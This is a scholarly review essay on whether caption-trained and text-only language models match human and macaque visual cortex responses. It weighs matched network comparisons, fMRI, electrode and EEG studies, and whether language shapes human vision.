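This result appears in fewer datasets than the original, and it is weaker in other ways too. The new analysis holds only SimCLR constant, whereas the old one held two networks constant. That makes it a less demanding test of CLIP, and category labels might also produce an effect that passes it. The leftward lean disappeared in every dataset. If training on captions had caused it, it should have remained, because this CLIP learned from captions too. The effect was also missing from the two datasets in which people were using language. A significance test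 can miss a small effect, but this pattern is hard to reconcile with a robust contribution from captions.

The advantage that Wang, Kay and colleagues had found shrank in much the same way. Chen and colleagues report that when Wang's group compared a CLIP-style network with a self-supervised one trained on the same photographs, the CLIP-style network was still ahead mainly in the extrastriate body area, which responds to bodies, and the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, in both hemispheres. Captions may help there because they describe what the people in a photograph are doing with each other. That would be a real contribution from language, but a much narrower one than a better match across high-level visual cortex.

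Conwell and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*, used Mu and colleagues' networks to predict high-resolution fMRI from the human ventral visual system. They compared networks with the same architecture and training photographs, and found no evidence that training with captions improved the predictions. They did find strong evidence that it improved predictions of how viewers said the pictures made them feel.

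That contrast fits the behavioural experiment by Demircan and colleagues, in which captions improved predictions of people's choices even when the photographs were the same. So far, matched comparisons favour captions more clearly for what people say and choose than for activity in their visual cortex. Feelings and choices depend on much more than vision, including what a person knows about the objects. Captions could carry some of that knowledge, and some of it may be absent from the visual areas.

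Conwell, Prince and colleagues' 2024 survey of vision networks agrees with the matched experiments and draws on a far larger comparison. The title of an earlier version mentions 1.8 billion regressions. The survey found that the choice of training photographs influenced a network's match with the brain more than the training objective did. This suggests that the data account for the larger part of CLIP's advantage. It also suggests that comparing a single caption-trained network with a single ImageNet network is rather uninformative, even when the comparison includes many brains.

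The three matched results range from no effect to an effect in two small areas or in two of four datasets, but they don't really contradict each other. An average over the whole ventral visual system can hide a small gain in the face and body areas. An analysis that examines one small ball of voxels at a time can detect such a gain, and partial correlations detect anything distinctive about CLIP even where its overall score is no higher. Chen and Bonner showed that most of any network's match with the brain comes from a few dimensions that nearly all networks share. If CLIP and SimCLR both have those dimensions, captions can only affect the small part of the match that remains.

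### Electrodes in people watching films

fMRI is slow and blurred, and electrodes inside the brain avoid both problems. Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks*, used recordings from seven young people with epilepsy, aged 4 to 19, who had 1,090 electrodes between them. Each watched a feature film. The researchers picked out two kinds of moment, the start of each spoken word and each cut to a new scene, and matched every such moment with a frame of the film. They then used regression to predict each electrode's activity from a network's embeddings, in short windows from two seconds before the moment to two seconds after.

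They tested many networks, but their most careful comparison again used Mu and colleagues' models. They compared SLIP, which adds captions to SimCLR's training, with SimCLR alone. Both models had the same architecture and training photographs, and received only the film frame.

| Moments in the film | Electrodes where SLIP predicted better | Average gain in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a spoken word | 218 (20%) | 0.046 |
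| Cut to a new scene | 73 (6.7%) | 0.024 |

SLIP scored higher at both kinds of moment at only 28 electrodes (2.6%). The gains from adding captions were small, but all the scores in this study were low, with an average correlation of 0.142 across all networks and electrodes. Trained networks beat untrained ones by an average of 0.107, a larger difference than captions made.

Networks trained on both images and text did better mainly at electrodes around the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and at some in the frontal lobe. These areas lie outside high-level visual cortex, and earlier research had linked most of them to combining sight with language or sound. SLIP also did better at more electrodes when a word had just begun, which makes sense because the patients were then listening as well as looking. The study is therefore better evidence about where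 the brain combines language and vision than about whether captions improve a model of visual cortex.

Comparing SLIP with SimCLR also does not isolate the effect of captions, because SLIP adds a second training task and a third view of every photograph. The resulting network is better overall. With the mid-sized transformer, SLIP was 8 percentage points more accurate than SimCLR on ImageNet. Some of the electrodes may simply have responded to things that a better vision network represents better.

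Subramaniam and colleagues considered this objection. They found that their networks trained on both images and text were worse at predicting the next word of the dialogue and at recognising scenes (54.3% accuracy on average) than their networks trained on only one (74.2%). That is a reasonable answer for the networks as a group, but it doesn't settle the question for SLIP and SimCLR, because SLIP, which was trained with captions, is also the better classifier. Comparing SimCLR with Mu and colleagues' plain CLIP would be cleaner, because those two differ much less in accuracy.

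### Adding pictures to language

*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2026) examined the reverse question of what images add to language models. Sixteen people thought about the meanings of 180 words during fMRI. Each word appeared either with six different pictures or in six different sentences, one at a time. The researchers used RSA to compare the brain responses with six vision-language models, including CLIP, and four text-only models.

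When the words came with pictures, every vision-language model matched the visual areas better than its text-only counterpart. VisualBERT, an older model that combines words with the output of an object detector, reached a correlation of 0.48, while CLIP and two others had correlations between 0.25 and 0.29. With sentences, correlations in the visual areas were below 0.10 for all models, and vision-language models had a much less consistent advantage.

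The picture result is less surprising given that the text-only models had no pictures to work with. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, giving all the models only the word. The match fell sharply for CLIP, VisualBERT and two other models, but hardly changed for LXMERT (another older model) and IDEFICS2 (a more recent one that generates text). CLIP's score had evidently depended on the picture in its input. LXMERT and IDEFICS2 seem to have learned something about the concepts during training that they could use without a picture.

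This shows that "vision-language model" covers systems that behave very differently. But the 2026 concept study can't show whether captions help a vision network, because it includes no network trained on images alone. Its models also differ in size, architecture, objective and quantity of training data, and the study says that the differences in their brain scores can't be attributed to any one of these. These factors are even harder to separate here than in the comparison of CLIP with ImageNet networks.

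### Is 15 million photographs too few for CLIP?

Chen and colleagues defend the language explanation against the matched comparisons by arguing that models which learn to match images with text need very large datasets to work properly. If so, training on only 15 million photographs would hold CLIP back more than SimCLR, and CLIP's weak results would be little evidence about the effect of captions. In support, they cite CLIP's accuracy at choosing the category name that best matches each ImageNet photograph, without any training on ImageNet's labels. OpenAI's CLIP scores 76.2%, while the version trained on YFCC15M scores 40.4%.

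These two figures come from different networks than the ones compared with the brain. The 76.2% is from OpenAI's best CLIP, but Chen and colleagues used the ResNet-50 version. The 40.4% is from the largest transformer that Mu and colleagues trained on the Flickr photographs. Chen and colleagues say they used a smaller one, and Mu and colleagues' mid-sized transformer scored 37.6%. Even so, CLIP clearly gets much better at this test with more data.

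The test is weak evidence of whether CLIP was handicapped relative to SimCLR, because it depends on the text encoder as much as on the image encoder, and only the image encoder is compared with the brain. SimCLR has no text encoder, so it can't be tested this way. A fairer check is to train a simple classifier on each network's image embeddings. On this measure, CLIP beat SimCLR at all three network sizes, even with only the Flickr photographs to learn from.

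| Vision Transformer | CLIP | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 59.3% | 58.1% |
| Base | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| Large | 70.5% | 66.7% |

SimCLR also did worse when trained on the Flickr photographs. Its base-size network reached 74.5% after learning from ImageNet's photographs without their labels, but 64.0% after learning from Flickr's. Some of this drop is expected because the test uses ImageNet's categories, but it means that both networks in the matched comparison were well below their best. Retraining the whole network on ImageNet's labels reverses the order, with SimCLR at 82.5% and CLIP at 80.5% for the base size, so neither is clearly the weaker network.

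It's also doubtful whether lower accuracy on ImageNet would make a network a worse model of the brain. Among the networks that Konkle and Alvarez tested, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were no more similar to visual cortex, and Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate networks were worse models of it. A CLIP model that recognises fewer ImageNet categories could still be just as good a model of the fusiform gyrus.

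If too little training data is a reason to discount CLIP's matched result, it is also a reason to discount the original comparison, in which ResNet and MoCo had far less data than CLIP. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a more definitive test would train ResNet-50 and MoCo on datasets comparable to CLIP's, and that their control made the results from healthy participants less robust. They rely more on a group of stroke patients, in whom the matched comparison did hold up.

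The reply does have some force on a different point, because captions may not help an image encoder much without large-scale training. In Mu and colleagues' training, CLIP had to pick the right caption out of 4,096, an eighth of the number in OpenAI's training. With fewer wrong captions to rule out, the encoder can succeed with cruder distinctions. The captions were also Flickr users' own titles and descriptions, which are often uninformative. Training on the same photographs with better captions, or more of them, might produce a larger effect.

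*Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (Yang, 2024) reports that as networks grew in size and training data, many of them lost the orderly match between layers and brain areas. CLIP was the exception, and its match became more orderly. Extra data may therefore have a different effect on a network that also learns from captions. This is only a hint, because the larger networks changed in more than one way.

Both may matter, with captions helping only when the network trains on a very large collection of photographs, but the available evidence can't confirm this. Chen and colleagues go further than that evidence allows when they conclude that language supervision, rather than dataset scale alone, underlies CLIP's closer match with visual cortex. They have no network trained on 400 million photographs without captions to compare with CLIP, and at 15 million photographs, captions made little consistent difference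 in healthy participants. Even if captions clearly improved the match, the role of human language would remain uncertain, since Conwell, McMahon and colleagues found similar patterns of prediction in macaques.

The missing comparison is now feasible. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes self-supervised networks trained on web-scale image collections in a controlled setup. An experiment on visual cortex would need to compare such a network with one trained with captions, using the same architecture and the same several hundred million photographs. It would also need a version of each trained on 15 million photographs, to show whether the effect of captions grows with the amount of data.

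## Why do language models that never saw an image predict brain responses to pictures?

A text-only language model is given a caption written by someone who saw the photograph. The caption records what that person picked out of the scene, such as people, places and food, and parts of high-level visual cortex respond selectively to these categories. This probably accounts for much of the match between text-only models and the brain. Word order seems to add little to the match, which is weakest in areas that respond to the layout of a scene.

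### From a caption to a brain response

*High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) used the NSD recordings, whose participants saw the photographs but not the captions. Its main language model was MPNet, which turns a whole sentence into a list of 768 numbers.

1. Give MPNet the five COCO captions of a photograph and average the five embeddings. No pixel contributes to the result.
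2. Fit a ridge regression that predicts each voxel's response from the average embedding.
3. Test the regression on the 515 photographs that all eight participants saw three times, which play no part in the fitting.

The predictions succeeded across large parts of the visual system. In every region tested, they were nearly as accurate as predicting one participant's response from the average of the other seven. RSA identified much the same areas.

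A regression fitted this way can predict brain responses from any sentence, including one that describes no photograph in the dataset. Doerig and colleagues wrote five sentences about people, such as "Some children playing", and five about places, such as "Houses along a street". The predicted responses to the two sets differed in known face, body and place areas, and the researchers also located food-selective areas using sentences about food. They chose the sentences informally and did not correct the resulting maps for the number of voxels tested, but the maps agree with decades of earlier work.

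Doerig and colleagues also ran the regression in reverse. They predicted the caption embedding from the voxels, then searched 3.1 million captions from another collection for the closest one. The captions they retrieved often described the photograph well. This shows that visual cortex carries enough information to find a suitable sentence. The brain doesn't have to store anything like a sentence, though, because a signal for "person, water, outdoors" would narrow the search a great deal.

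MPNet never saw an image, but its developers had tuned it, partly on COCO, to give similar embeddings to different captions of the same photograph. It therefore learned which sentences people use for the same scene. This tuning may improve the match with brain responses, but it isn't necessary for predicting them. Bavaresco and colleagues also tested BERT and GPT-2, which lack it, and each model they tested predicted at least 90% of the voxels in face-, body- and place-selective areas better than chance.

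### Word meanings and word order

Doerig and colleagues tested which parts of a caption matter by comparing full captions with reduced versions, using RSA in early visual cortex and three high-level regions. The table illustrates the comparisons with the caption "A man rides a giant wave on his surfboard."

| Input | Example | Match with the brain, compared with the full caption |
|---|---|---|
| Category labels, as a yes-or-no list | person, surfboard | Worse in all four regions |
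| Category words, embedded together | "person surfboard" | Worse in all four regions |
| Nouns only | "man wave surfboard" | Worse, except in early visual cortex |
| Verbs only | "rides" | Worse in all four regions |
| Every word embedded separately, then averaged | "a", "man", "rides" and so on | Worse in all four regions |
| All the words in scrambled order | "wave his a rides man on giant surfboard a" | About the same |

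The advantage over category labels is easy to explain, because captions also mention locations and some high-level areas respond specifically to places.

The last two rows seem to conflict. Embedding the words separately makes the match worse, which Doerig and colleagues take as evidence that the relations between words matter. But scrambling the sentence destroys most of its grammar and changes little, since the embeddings of scrambled and original captions correlate at 0.91. MPNet may recover the meaning from the scrambled words. Doerig and colleagues give the example "road a dirt car driving is a on", which can hardly mean anything but a car driving on a dirt road. It is also possible that weighting explains the difference. A plain average gives "a" and "on" as much weight as "surfboard", whereas MPNet can give more weight to the informative words when it receives them together. In that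 case, part of the benefit of the full caption comes from better weighting rather than from the relations between words.

Conwell, Prince and colleagues manipulated syntax in a 2024 study, *Rethinking language-alignment in human visual cortex with syntax manipulation and word models*. Bavaresco and colleagues cite it, along with Doerig and colleagues, as evidence that captions predict responses in high-level visual areas mainly because of what their words mean.

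Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method, comparing brain responses with each layer of 14 language models. The match was already present in the first layer, rose quickly and then levelled off. If it depended on grammar, it should have kept growing through the layers as a model combines words into phrases. Across models, the strength of the match in the first layer almost perfectly predicted the level it eventually reached (r = 0.97). They describe this as closer to a "bag of concepts" than to a structured sentence.

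Bavaresco and colleagues give syntax a larger role. In the two models that matched the brain best, the scores peaked in the middle-to-late layers, just after a stage where the embeddings vary along unusually many independent directions. Earlier research had linked that stage to the emergence of abstract meaning and syntax. But the two emerge together there, so we can't tell from the peak which one helps.

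COCO captions are also a poor test of syntax, because their words usually allow only one sensible arrangement. A better test would use pairs of photographs whose captions contain the same words, such as a dog chasing a child and a child chasing a dog. A bag of words cannot distinguish the two, so if visual cortex does, its responses must depend on the relation between the dog and the child.

### Better captions and better text models

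The quality of the caption also matters. Bavaresco and colleagues had five vision-language models describe the 906 NSD photographs that all participants saw, and compared the results with the human-written COCO captions. For one photograph, the COCO caption mentions only a train on tracks in the country. The caption from the model Molmo also mentions the locomotive's colours, the rust on the tracks, the hills and the power lines.

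| Caption source | Average words | Perplexity | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (COCO) | 11 | 134 | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 11 | 50 | 6% |
| LLaVA OneVision | 13 | 39 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28 | 19 | 12% |
| Pixtral | 31 | 15 | 12% |
| Molmo | 37 | 13 | 16% |

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N words it is

$$
\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)
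$$

where P is the probability the model gives to each word after reading the words before it. A perplexity of 134 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 134 equally likely words. Bavaresco and colleagues use low perplexity as a sign of fluent writing, although language models naturally find machine-written text less surprising.

In encoding models, the COCO captions were the least predictive of the six caption types. With the text model Qwen3 Embedding, they gave estimated correlations of 0.34 in body areas, 0.29 in face areas and 0.32 in place areas. The best machine captions reached 0.37, 0.31 and 0.36. Length can't fully explain the gap, because Phi-4's captions are as short as COCO's and still did slightly better.

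These gains are small, and they don't show that machines describe pictures better than people. Bavaresco and colleagues used one randomly chosen human caption from COCO per photograph. When they averaged the embeddings of all five captions, as Doerig and colleagues had done, the human captions did about as well as the machine ones. A single online worker's caption is evidently noisy, and averaging removes some of the noise.

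The choice of language model had a more consistent effect. GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 are autoregressive models, trained to predict the next word. Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding are text embedders, trained further to place texts with similar meanings close together. The embedders matched both the brain and people's judgements better. This fits the idea that the match depends on meaning, because predicting the next word also requires details of grammar and style that have no counterpart in a photograph.

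The best caption embeddings predicted voxel responses almost as well as image features from ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer, and matched the brain's similarity structure about equally well. But in that comparison, both captions and images accounted for less than half of the explainable variance, so two models can score the same while both miss most of what a region represents.

Captions did even better at predicting people's judgements. The NSD participants had arranged 100 of the photographs by similarity, and several combinations of machine captions and text embedders matched the arrangements more closely than any of the image features. Pixtral's captions with Qwen3 Embedding came close to the lower bound of the noise ceiling. Captions had an advantage in this task because people tend to group photographs by meaning and may even name the groups to themselves.

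### Judging captions instead of pictures

People can also do the language model's task by judging descriptions without the pictures. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) had 63 people arrange 100 NSD photographs by similarity in one session and 100 captions of the same photographs in another, at least a week apart. Averaged over participants, the two sets of dissimilarities correlated at 0.781.

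The correlation between one person's arrangement of the pictures and another person's arrangement of the captions was far lower, at 0.161 on average. Averaging across people removes individual differences as well as noise, so the higher figure measures what the group has in common, not how closely any one person's two arrangements agree.

Simkova and colleagues then used the judgements to predict the brain responses of the eight NSD participants. They fitted a weight for each judge's dissimilarity matrix on 70 of the items and tested the weights on the other 30. The peak correlation with brain responses was 0.363 for judgements of pictures and 0.353 for judgements of captions, in much the same mid- and high-level visual areas. The match persisted when they used only judgements from the first session, before the people judging captions had seen the photographs.

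When the researchers combined similarity judgements of captions and pictures in one model, captions explained at most 2.5% of the variance beyond what pictures explained, and pictures explained at most 3.7% beyond captions. Neither effect survived correction for multiple tests. A sentence describing a picture therefore captures most of the similarity structure that predicts responses in visual cortex.

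There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, participants may have pictured the scenes as they read, which would make their caption judgements partly visual. Simkova and colleagues point out that MPNet, which was trained only on text, shows a similar pattern, so imagery is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The second reason, the choice of photographs, is harder to dismiss. NSD's designers selected the 100 pictures to cover as wide a range of caption meanings as possible. The agreement might be much weaker for 100 photographs of kitchens, because pictures that differ greatly in meaning are easy to sort by their captions.

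### Where the match holds

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla divided the whole cortex into 180 areas per hemisphere and used RSA to compare the NSD responses in each area with 17 vision models and with 14 language models given the captions. They also compared the participants' dissimilarity matrices with one another to find where in the brain people represent the pictures similarly.

Agreement between participants was strongest in early visual cortex, a ventral region and a lateral region. The ventral region, on the underside of the brain, responds to scenes, and its responses placed the photographs along a gradient from wide views to single objects. The lateral region, on the side of the brain, is near areas involved in perceiving bodies, movement and social interaction. Its responses mainly separated photographs with people or animals from those without.

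Vision models matched early visual cortex, the ventral scene region and the lateral region. Language models matched mainly the lateral region, where they did better than the vision models, and their scores in the other two regions were near zero or negative.

Captions leave out much of what the ventral region seems to distinguish. "A train on the tracks" fits both a close-up of a locomotive and a distant view across a valley. A language model places the two photographs close together, but a brain area that responds to the extent of the view should separate them. By contrast, almost any caption indicates whether there is a person in the picture.

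A negative score means that pictures a language model represents as similar tend to produce different responses in the brain area. But part of the negative result may come from how the researchers chose the layer. For each model, they took the layer with the score furthest from zero, so they would choose a layer at −0.05 over one at +0.03. In the ventral region, the average score across models was negligible at every layer, which is more consistent with no relationship than with a negative one.

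This result seems to contradict Doerig and colleagues, who found that caption embeddings match ventral areas. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla suggest that the kind of language model explains the difference. They used only autoregressive models, while Doerig and colleagues used MPNet, which is trained to group sentences with similar meanings. Bavaresco and colleagues' results partly support this explanation, since their two text embedders matched place-selective areas well only in late layers, where such training should have the greatest effect. However, their autoregressive models also matched these areas significantly in most participants. The two studies define their areas differently, so they may be measuring partly different tissue.

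The map supports a more sceptical view, in which high-level visual cortex represents visual information and language models match it only where visual and verbal similarity happen to coincide. Across brain areas, the match with vision models closely tracked the agreement between participants (R² = 0.94 for a fitted curve), but the match with language models did not. An earlier version of the study, *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025), states in its abstract that vision networks, but not language models, capture this organisation.

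Two older studies also place the more abstract information towards the edge of visual cortex. Bonner and Epstein (2021), in *Object representations in the human brain reflect the co-occurrence statistics*, modelled which objects tend to appear together. Their model explained more than the objects' size and stability did in the front of the parahippocampal place area, a scene-selective region, but not in the rest of it. Popham and colleagues (2021), in *Visual and linguistic semantic representations are aligned at the border of human visual cortex*, found that areas just behind the border respond to seen categories and areas just in front of it respond to the same categories in language. The visual and language maps join smoothly, so a language model could match responses near the border even if the areas behind it are purely visual.

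The sceptical view is convincing for the ventral scene region but not for the lateral one, where caption embeddings fit better than image features. The main dimension of the lateral region separates pictures with living things from pictures without. When Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla removed this dimension, agreement between participants fell by 30%, compared with 8% in early visual cortex and 4% in the ventral region. They did not repeat this test with the language models, but captions may match the lateral region largely because they mention people and animals.

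### When the match appears

fMRI is too slow to show whether the match with language arises as soon as a person sees the picture or only later. Rong, Gifford and colleagues (2025), in *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp every few milliseconds. Ten people had viewed 16,740 THINGS images. GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, wrote five descriptions of each, and a text-only model from OpenAI embedded them.

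The researchers fitted regressions at every electrode and time point, using the text embeddings, the features of a vision network called CORnet-S, or both. To use both, they joined the vision features X and the text features Y as [(1 − α)X, αY] and chose the weight α based on the data.

Predictions from the vision network were most accurate 110 milliseconds after the image appeared, and predictions from the text at 365 milliseconds. The second figure is rather uncertain (95% interval: 185 to 370 milliseconds), probably because the text contributed in two stages. At about 200 milliseconds its own contribution was limited to electrodes over the temporal and occipital lobes, and by 365 milliseconds it had spread to those over the parietal and frontal lobes.

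The combined model did better than either part alone, and better than CLIP and VisualBERT. Descriptions assigned to the wrong images brought no improvement, so the gain did not come merely from adding predictors. Nouns and adjectives from the descriptions helped, but verbs did not, possibly because THINGS photographs show single objects and few actions.

Rong and colleagues compare the later stage with the N400, a brain response associated with retrieving meaning from memory. If they are right, some of the match with language models reflects what people know about an object after recognising it, rather than how they see it. Viewers might also silently name the object, and participants in the NSD, who had to remember thousands of photographs, could have done so by describing them to themselves. Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out inner speech, although it can't explain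 why captions also predict responses in macaques.

### Training a vision network to output caption embeddings

If caption embeddings describe high-level visual cortex's representations well, a vision network that learns to produce them should become more like the brain. Doerig and colleagues tested this with a ten-layer recurrent network, in which later layers also send signals back to earlier ones. They trained it on 48,236 COCO photographs that are not in the NSD to output MPNet's embedding of each photograph's captions. A control network had the same architecture, photographs and random starting values, but learned to output COCO's category labels.

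The network trained on caption embeddings matched a wide range of high-level visual areas better than the control did, and the result was the same with a ResNet-50. The caption-trained network's features predicted category labels about as well as the control's did and predicted caption embeddings better. Training on captions therefore added information without losing category information.

In nearly every comparison, it also matched the brain better than 13 other networks, including CLIP and a network trained on 914 million images. Familiarity with COCO photographs doesn't seem to be the reason, because networks trained on COCO's labels did no better than networks trained on EcoSet's labels. The small number of photographs somewhat understates the training data involved, since MPNet had already learned from a very large amount of text.

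This matched comparison favours captions more clearly than the comparisons of CLIP with SimCLR do. But the alternative here was a list of 80 categories, whereas a caption embedding places every scene at a graded distance from every other. The experiment shows that this richer target is better than a list of labels, but it doesn't show whether the target has to come from language.

The trained network also matched the brain better than the caption embeddings did. Its features must therefore retain information from the pixels that the captions omit, such as the positions of objects, and visual cortex seems to retain it too.

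### Do images and text converge on the same structure?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general explanation for the match. It shows that vision models and language models represent the distances between items more similarly as they grow. Huh and colleagues hypothesize that both are approaching a single statistical model of the world, because pictures and text record the same reality. If human vision approaches the same model, a text-only model should match visual cortex without having seen an image.

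*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the assumption behind the mathematical argument, which is that every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text. The argument concerns how often things occur together, measured by pointwise mutual information:

$$
\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}
$$

If dogs and leads occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. Under the one-to-one assumption, this value is the same in photographs as in text. A vision model and a language model that both learn vectors whose dot products equal the PMI will produce the same table of dot products. Two sets of vectors with the same table can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves every distance unchanged, so RSA would show a perfect match.

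*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identifies, for each word, the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. These directions mostly agree between vision and language models after a rotation. Adding a rotated direction from a text-only model to part of an image's representation in a vision-language model changed which object the model reported in that part of the image. However, the vision-language model also learned from text, so this transfer doesn't show that images alone lead to the same directions.

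*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that embeddings learned from different kinds of data agree, but calls the further claim about an underlying reality unmotivated. The brain data can be explained without that claim, because people write captions about the things they notice and language models have learned which of those things are alike.

The one-to-one assumption is also false for captions, because many different photographs fit "a train on the tracks". Image and text models can only converge on what both images and text record. This fits the brain data fairly well. Language models match responses well in regions that mainly distinguish whether a picture contains people or animals, but next-word predictors match little or not at all in regions that mainly distinguish how far the view extends.

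## Does the match show that language shapes human vision?

Even a reliably better match between visual cortex and networks trained with captions would not show that language shapes human vision. Text-only language models also predict visual responses in macaques, which have no language, so most of what these models capture in people probably doesn't come from language. The best evidence that language influences vision comes from stroke patients. Their visual cortex matched CLIP less well when its connection to a language area was in worse condition, but the result is statistically fragile.

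### From a better fit to a claim about people

In *Visual cortex through the lens of language*, Wen and Bi (2025) argue that theories of how visual cortex is organised should give language a special place. They cite the closer fit of networks such as CLIP, along with a patient study in which damage to a connection between language and visual areas was associated with altered responses in visual cortex. They conclude that language "shapes specific functions of the visual cortex".

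They also draw on research with infants. In a typical experiment, nine-month-olds see several animals while hearing a new noun ("look at the toma"), a phrase without one ("look at this") or a tone. The infants then see a new animal and something from another category, such as a fruit. Only those who heard the noun show signs of having formed the category. Words can evidently help infants categorise, but these experiments measure behaviour and don't show whether anything has changed in visual cortex.

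The argument from CLIP depends on captions being the cause of the network's better fit, which the matched comparisons leave in doubt. Even if captions are the cause, it doesn't follow that the brain acquired the same structure through language. Captions may instead record structure that people learn by seeing. Chen and colleagues give the example of a hammer and a hand, which are related in language but also in the actions people see. CLIP could learn the connection from captions while a person learns it by watching a carpenter.

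### The argument from animals without language

In *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025), Conwell and colleagues test the rival view on macaques. They reason that if a language model's success at predicting human visual responses is evidence that language has reshaped vision, the same model should predict responses less well in macaques, which have no language. They call this test the "monkey razor".

The researchers used data from the four NSD participants who had seen all 1,000 shared photographs three times, and showed the same photographs to six macaques. Electrodes recorded from 394 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of five monkeys and from 34 sites in V1 of the sixth. The researchers fitted encoding models using 13 self-supervised vision networks, 16 text-only language models and 10 multimodal networks, including CLIP and SLIP. The table gives the average correlation between predicted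 and measured responses.

| Region | Vision | Language | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| Macaque V1 | 0.341 | 0.107 | 0.348 |

The language models did about as well in macaque IT as in human high-level cortex. They did much worse in the early visual areas of both species, so they aren't flexible enough to predict just any visual response. Language models that predicted human responses better also tended to predict monkey responses better, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The reason some language models match better than others is therefore unlikely to be specific to brains that have language.

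The language models reached 91% of the vision networks' score in people but only 77% in macaques, which could be taken as evidence that language shapes human vision. But the macaque averages are imprecise (the 95% interval for the language models runs from 0.265 to 0.42), and comparing fMRI with electrode recordings adds further uncertainty.

Conwell and colleagues used variance partitioning to look for anything specific to people in the human responses. Their predictors were the monkeys' responses, the best vision network and the best language model. The table divides up the variance that these three predictors explained together.

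| Predictors that account for it | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Monkeys, vision network and language model | 46.6% |
| Monkeys and language model | 12.1% |
| Monkeys and vision network | 8.3% |
| Vision network alone | 18.4% |
| Language model alone | 14.6% |

The other two combinations, monkeys alone and the two models without the monkeys, came to about zero. So two thirds of the explained variance in human high-level cortex also appears in monkeys. The language model's unique share was slightly smaller than the vision network's, and Conwell and colleagues argue that it should have been larger if language were what sets human cortex apart.

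That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because language could contribute something to human cortex without contributing more than everything else does. The vision network learned from images alone, so capturing the responses behind its 18.4% doesn't require language, yet the monkey recordings miss them. A few hundred recording sites can't cover everything that IT represents, and such gaps probably account for part of the language model's 14.6% as well.

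The 12.1% that the monkeys share with the language model is better evidence for the rival view. Here the captions describe something that a monkey's brain represents without language and that the vision network did not learn from images.

One result is compatible with a human-specific effect. When the researchers reversed the analysis and predicted the monkeys' responses, the vision network had a unique share of 11.8% and the language model had almost none. In people, the language model's unique contribution was greatest towards the front and side of visual cortex, particularly in the extrastriate body area. Conwell and colleagues suggest that this area represents how bodies and objects are arranged in a scene, and that some aspects of this representation may be unique to humans.

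Other research on monkeys fits the rival view. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, scanned three macaques that knew certain fruits and vegetables from their diet. A classifier learned to distinguish the brain's responses to red, green and yellow gratings. In several colour-sensitive areas, it could then identify a food's normal colour, such as red for a strawberry, from the response to a grey picture more accurately than chance. Visual cortex can therefore represent a fact about an object that the picture doesn't show, even when the animal has no word for it. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) also studies monkeys, using vision-language models to describe in words what individual neurons in visual cortex respond to.

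Conwell and colleagues argue that, all else being equal, an effect that holds in both people and monkeys cannot be due to language. This is a good argument against treating the match with captions as a sign of language, because the match doesn't need language, but it is weaker as an argument that language has no influence at all. If language made human visual cortex slightly more caption-like than it would otherwise be, captions would still predict responses in both species, and only a small difference between the species would reveal the effect.

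The monkeys and people also differed in more than language. The monkeys saw each photograph for 150 milliseconds while they stared at a fixed point for a reward, whereas the people saw each one for three seconds and had to remember it. The monkeys had also seen few natural scenes in their lives. These differences make it hard to interpret a small gap between the species, whether or not it seems to support an effect of language.

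### A conflicting comparison of people and macaques

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in a conference abstract, *When Vision Learns to Speak*. They showed people and macaques the same naturalistic pictures and compared the responses with CLIP and MoCo, which learned from images alone. The two species shared tuning to core visual features. Beyond those features, CLIP predicted the human responses better, while the macaque responses agreed more with MoCo and with low-level image statistics. They infer that language and action systems have retuned human visual cortex during evolution.

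The abstract gives no scores or numbers of participants, so the size of the difference is unknown. The two studies also conflict mostly about people, in whom Wen and colleagues found an advantage for one kind of network and Conwell and colleagues found none. In macaques, Conwell and colleagues' averages lean slightly the same way as Wen's result, with 0.441 for the vision networks and 0.415 for the multimodal ones, but the uncertainty is much larger than the gap.

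The choice of networks could explain this. Conwell and colleagues averaged over 23 networks, some of them trained on the same photographs, while Wen and colleagues name only CLIP and MoCo. Wen and colleagues may have used the same versions as Chen and colleagues, whose study shares two authors with theirs. If so, CLIP had the advantage of being trained on far more images than MoCo, and more varied ones.

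Training data might explain why the ranking of the same two networks reversed in macaques, without language playing any part. People have seen a much more varied world than laboratory monkeys have, so a network trained on 400 million varied photographs might fit human vision better, while one trained on fewer might fit the monkeys' vision better.

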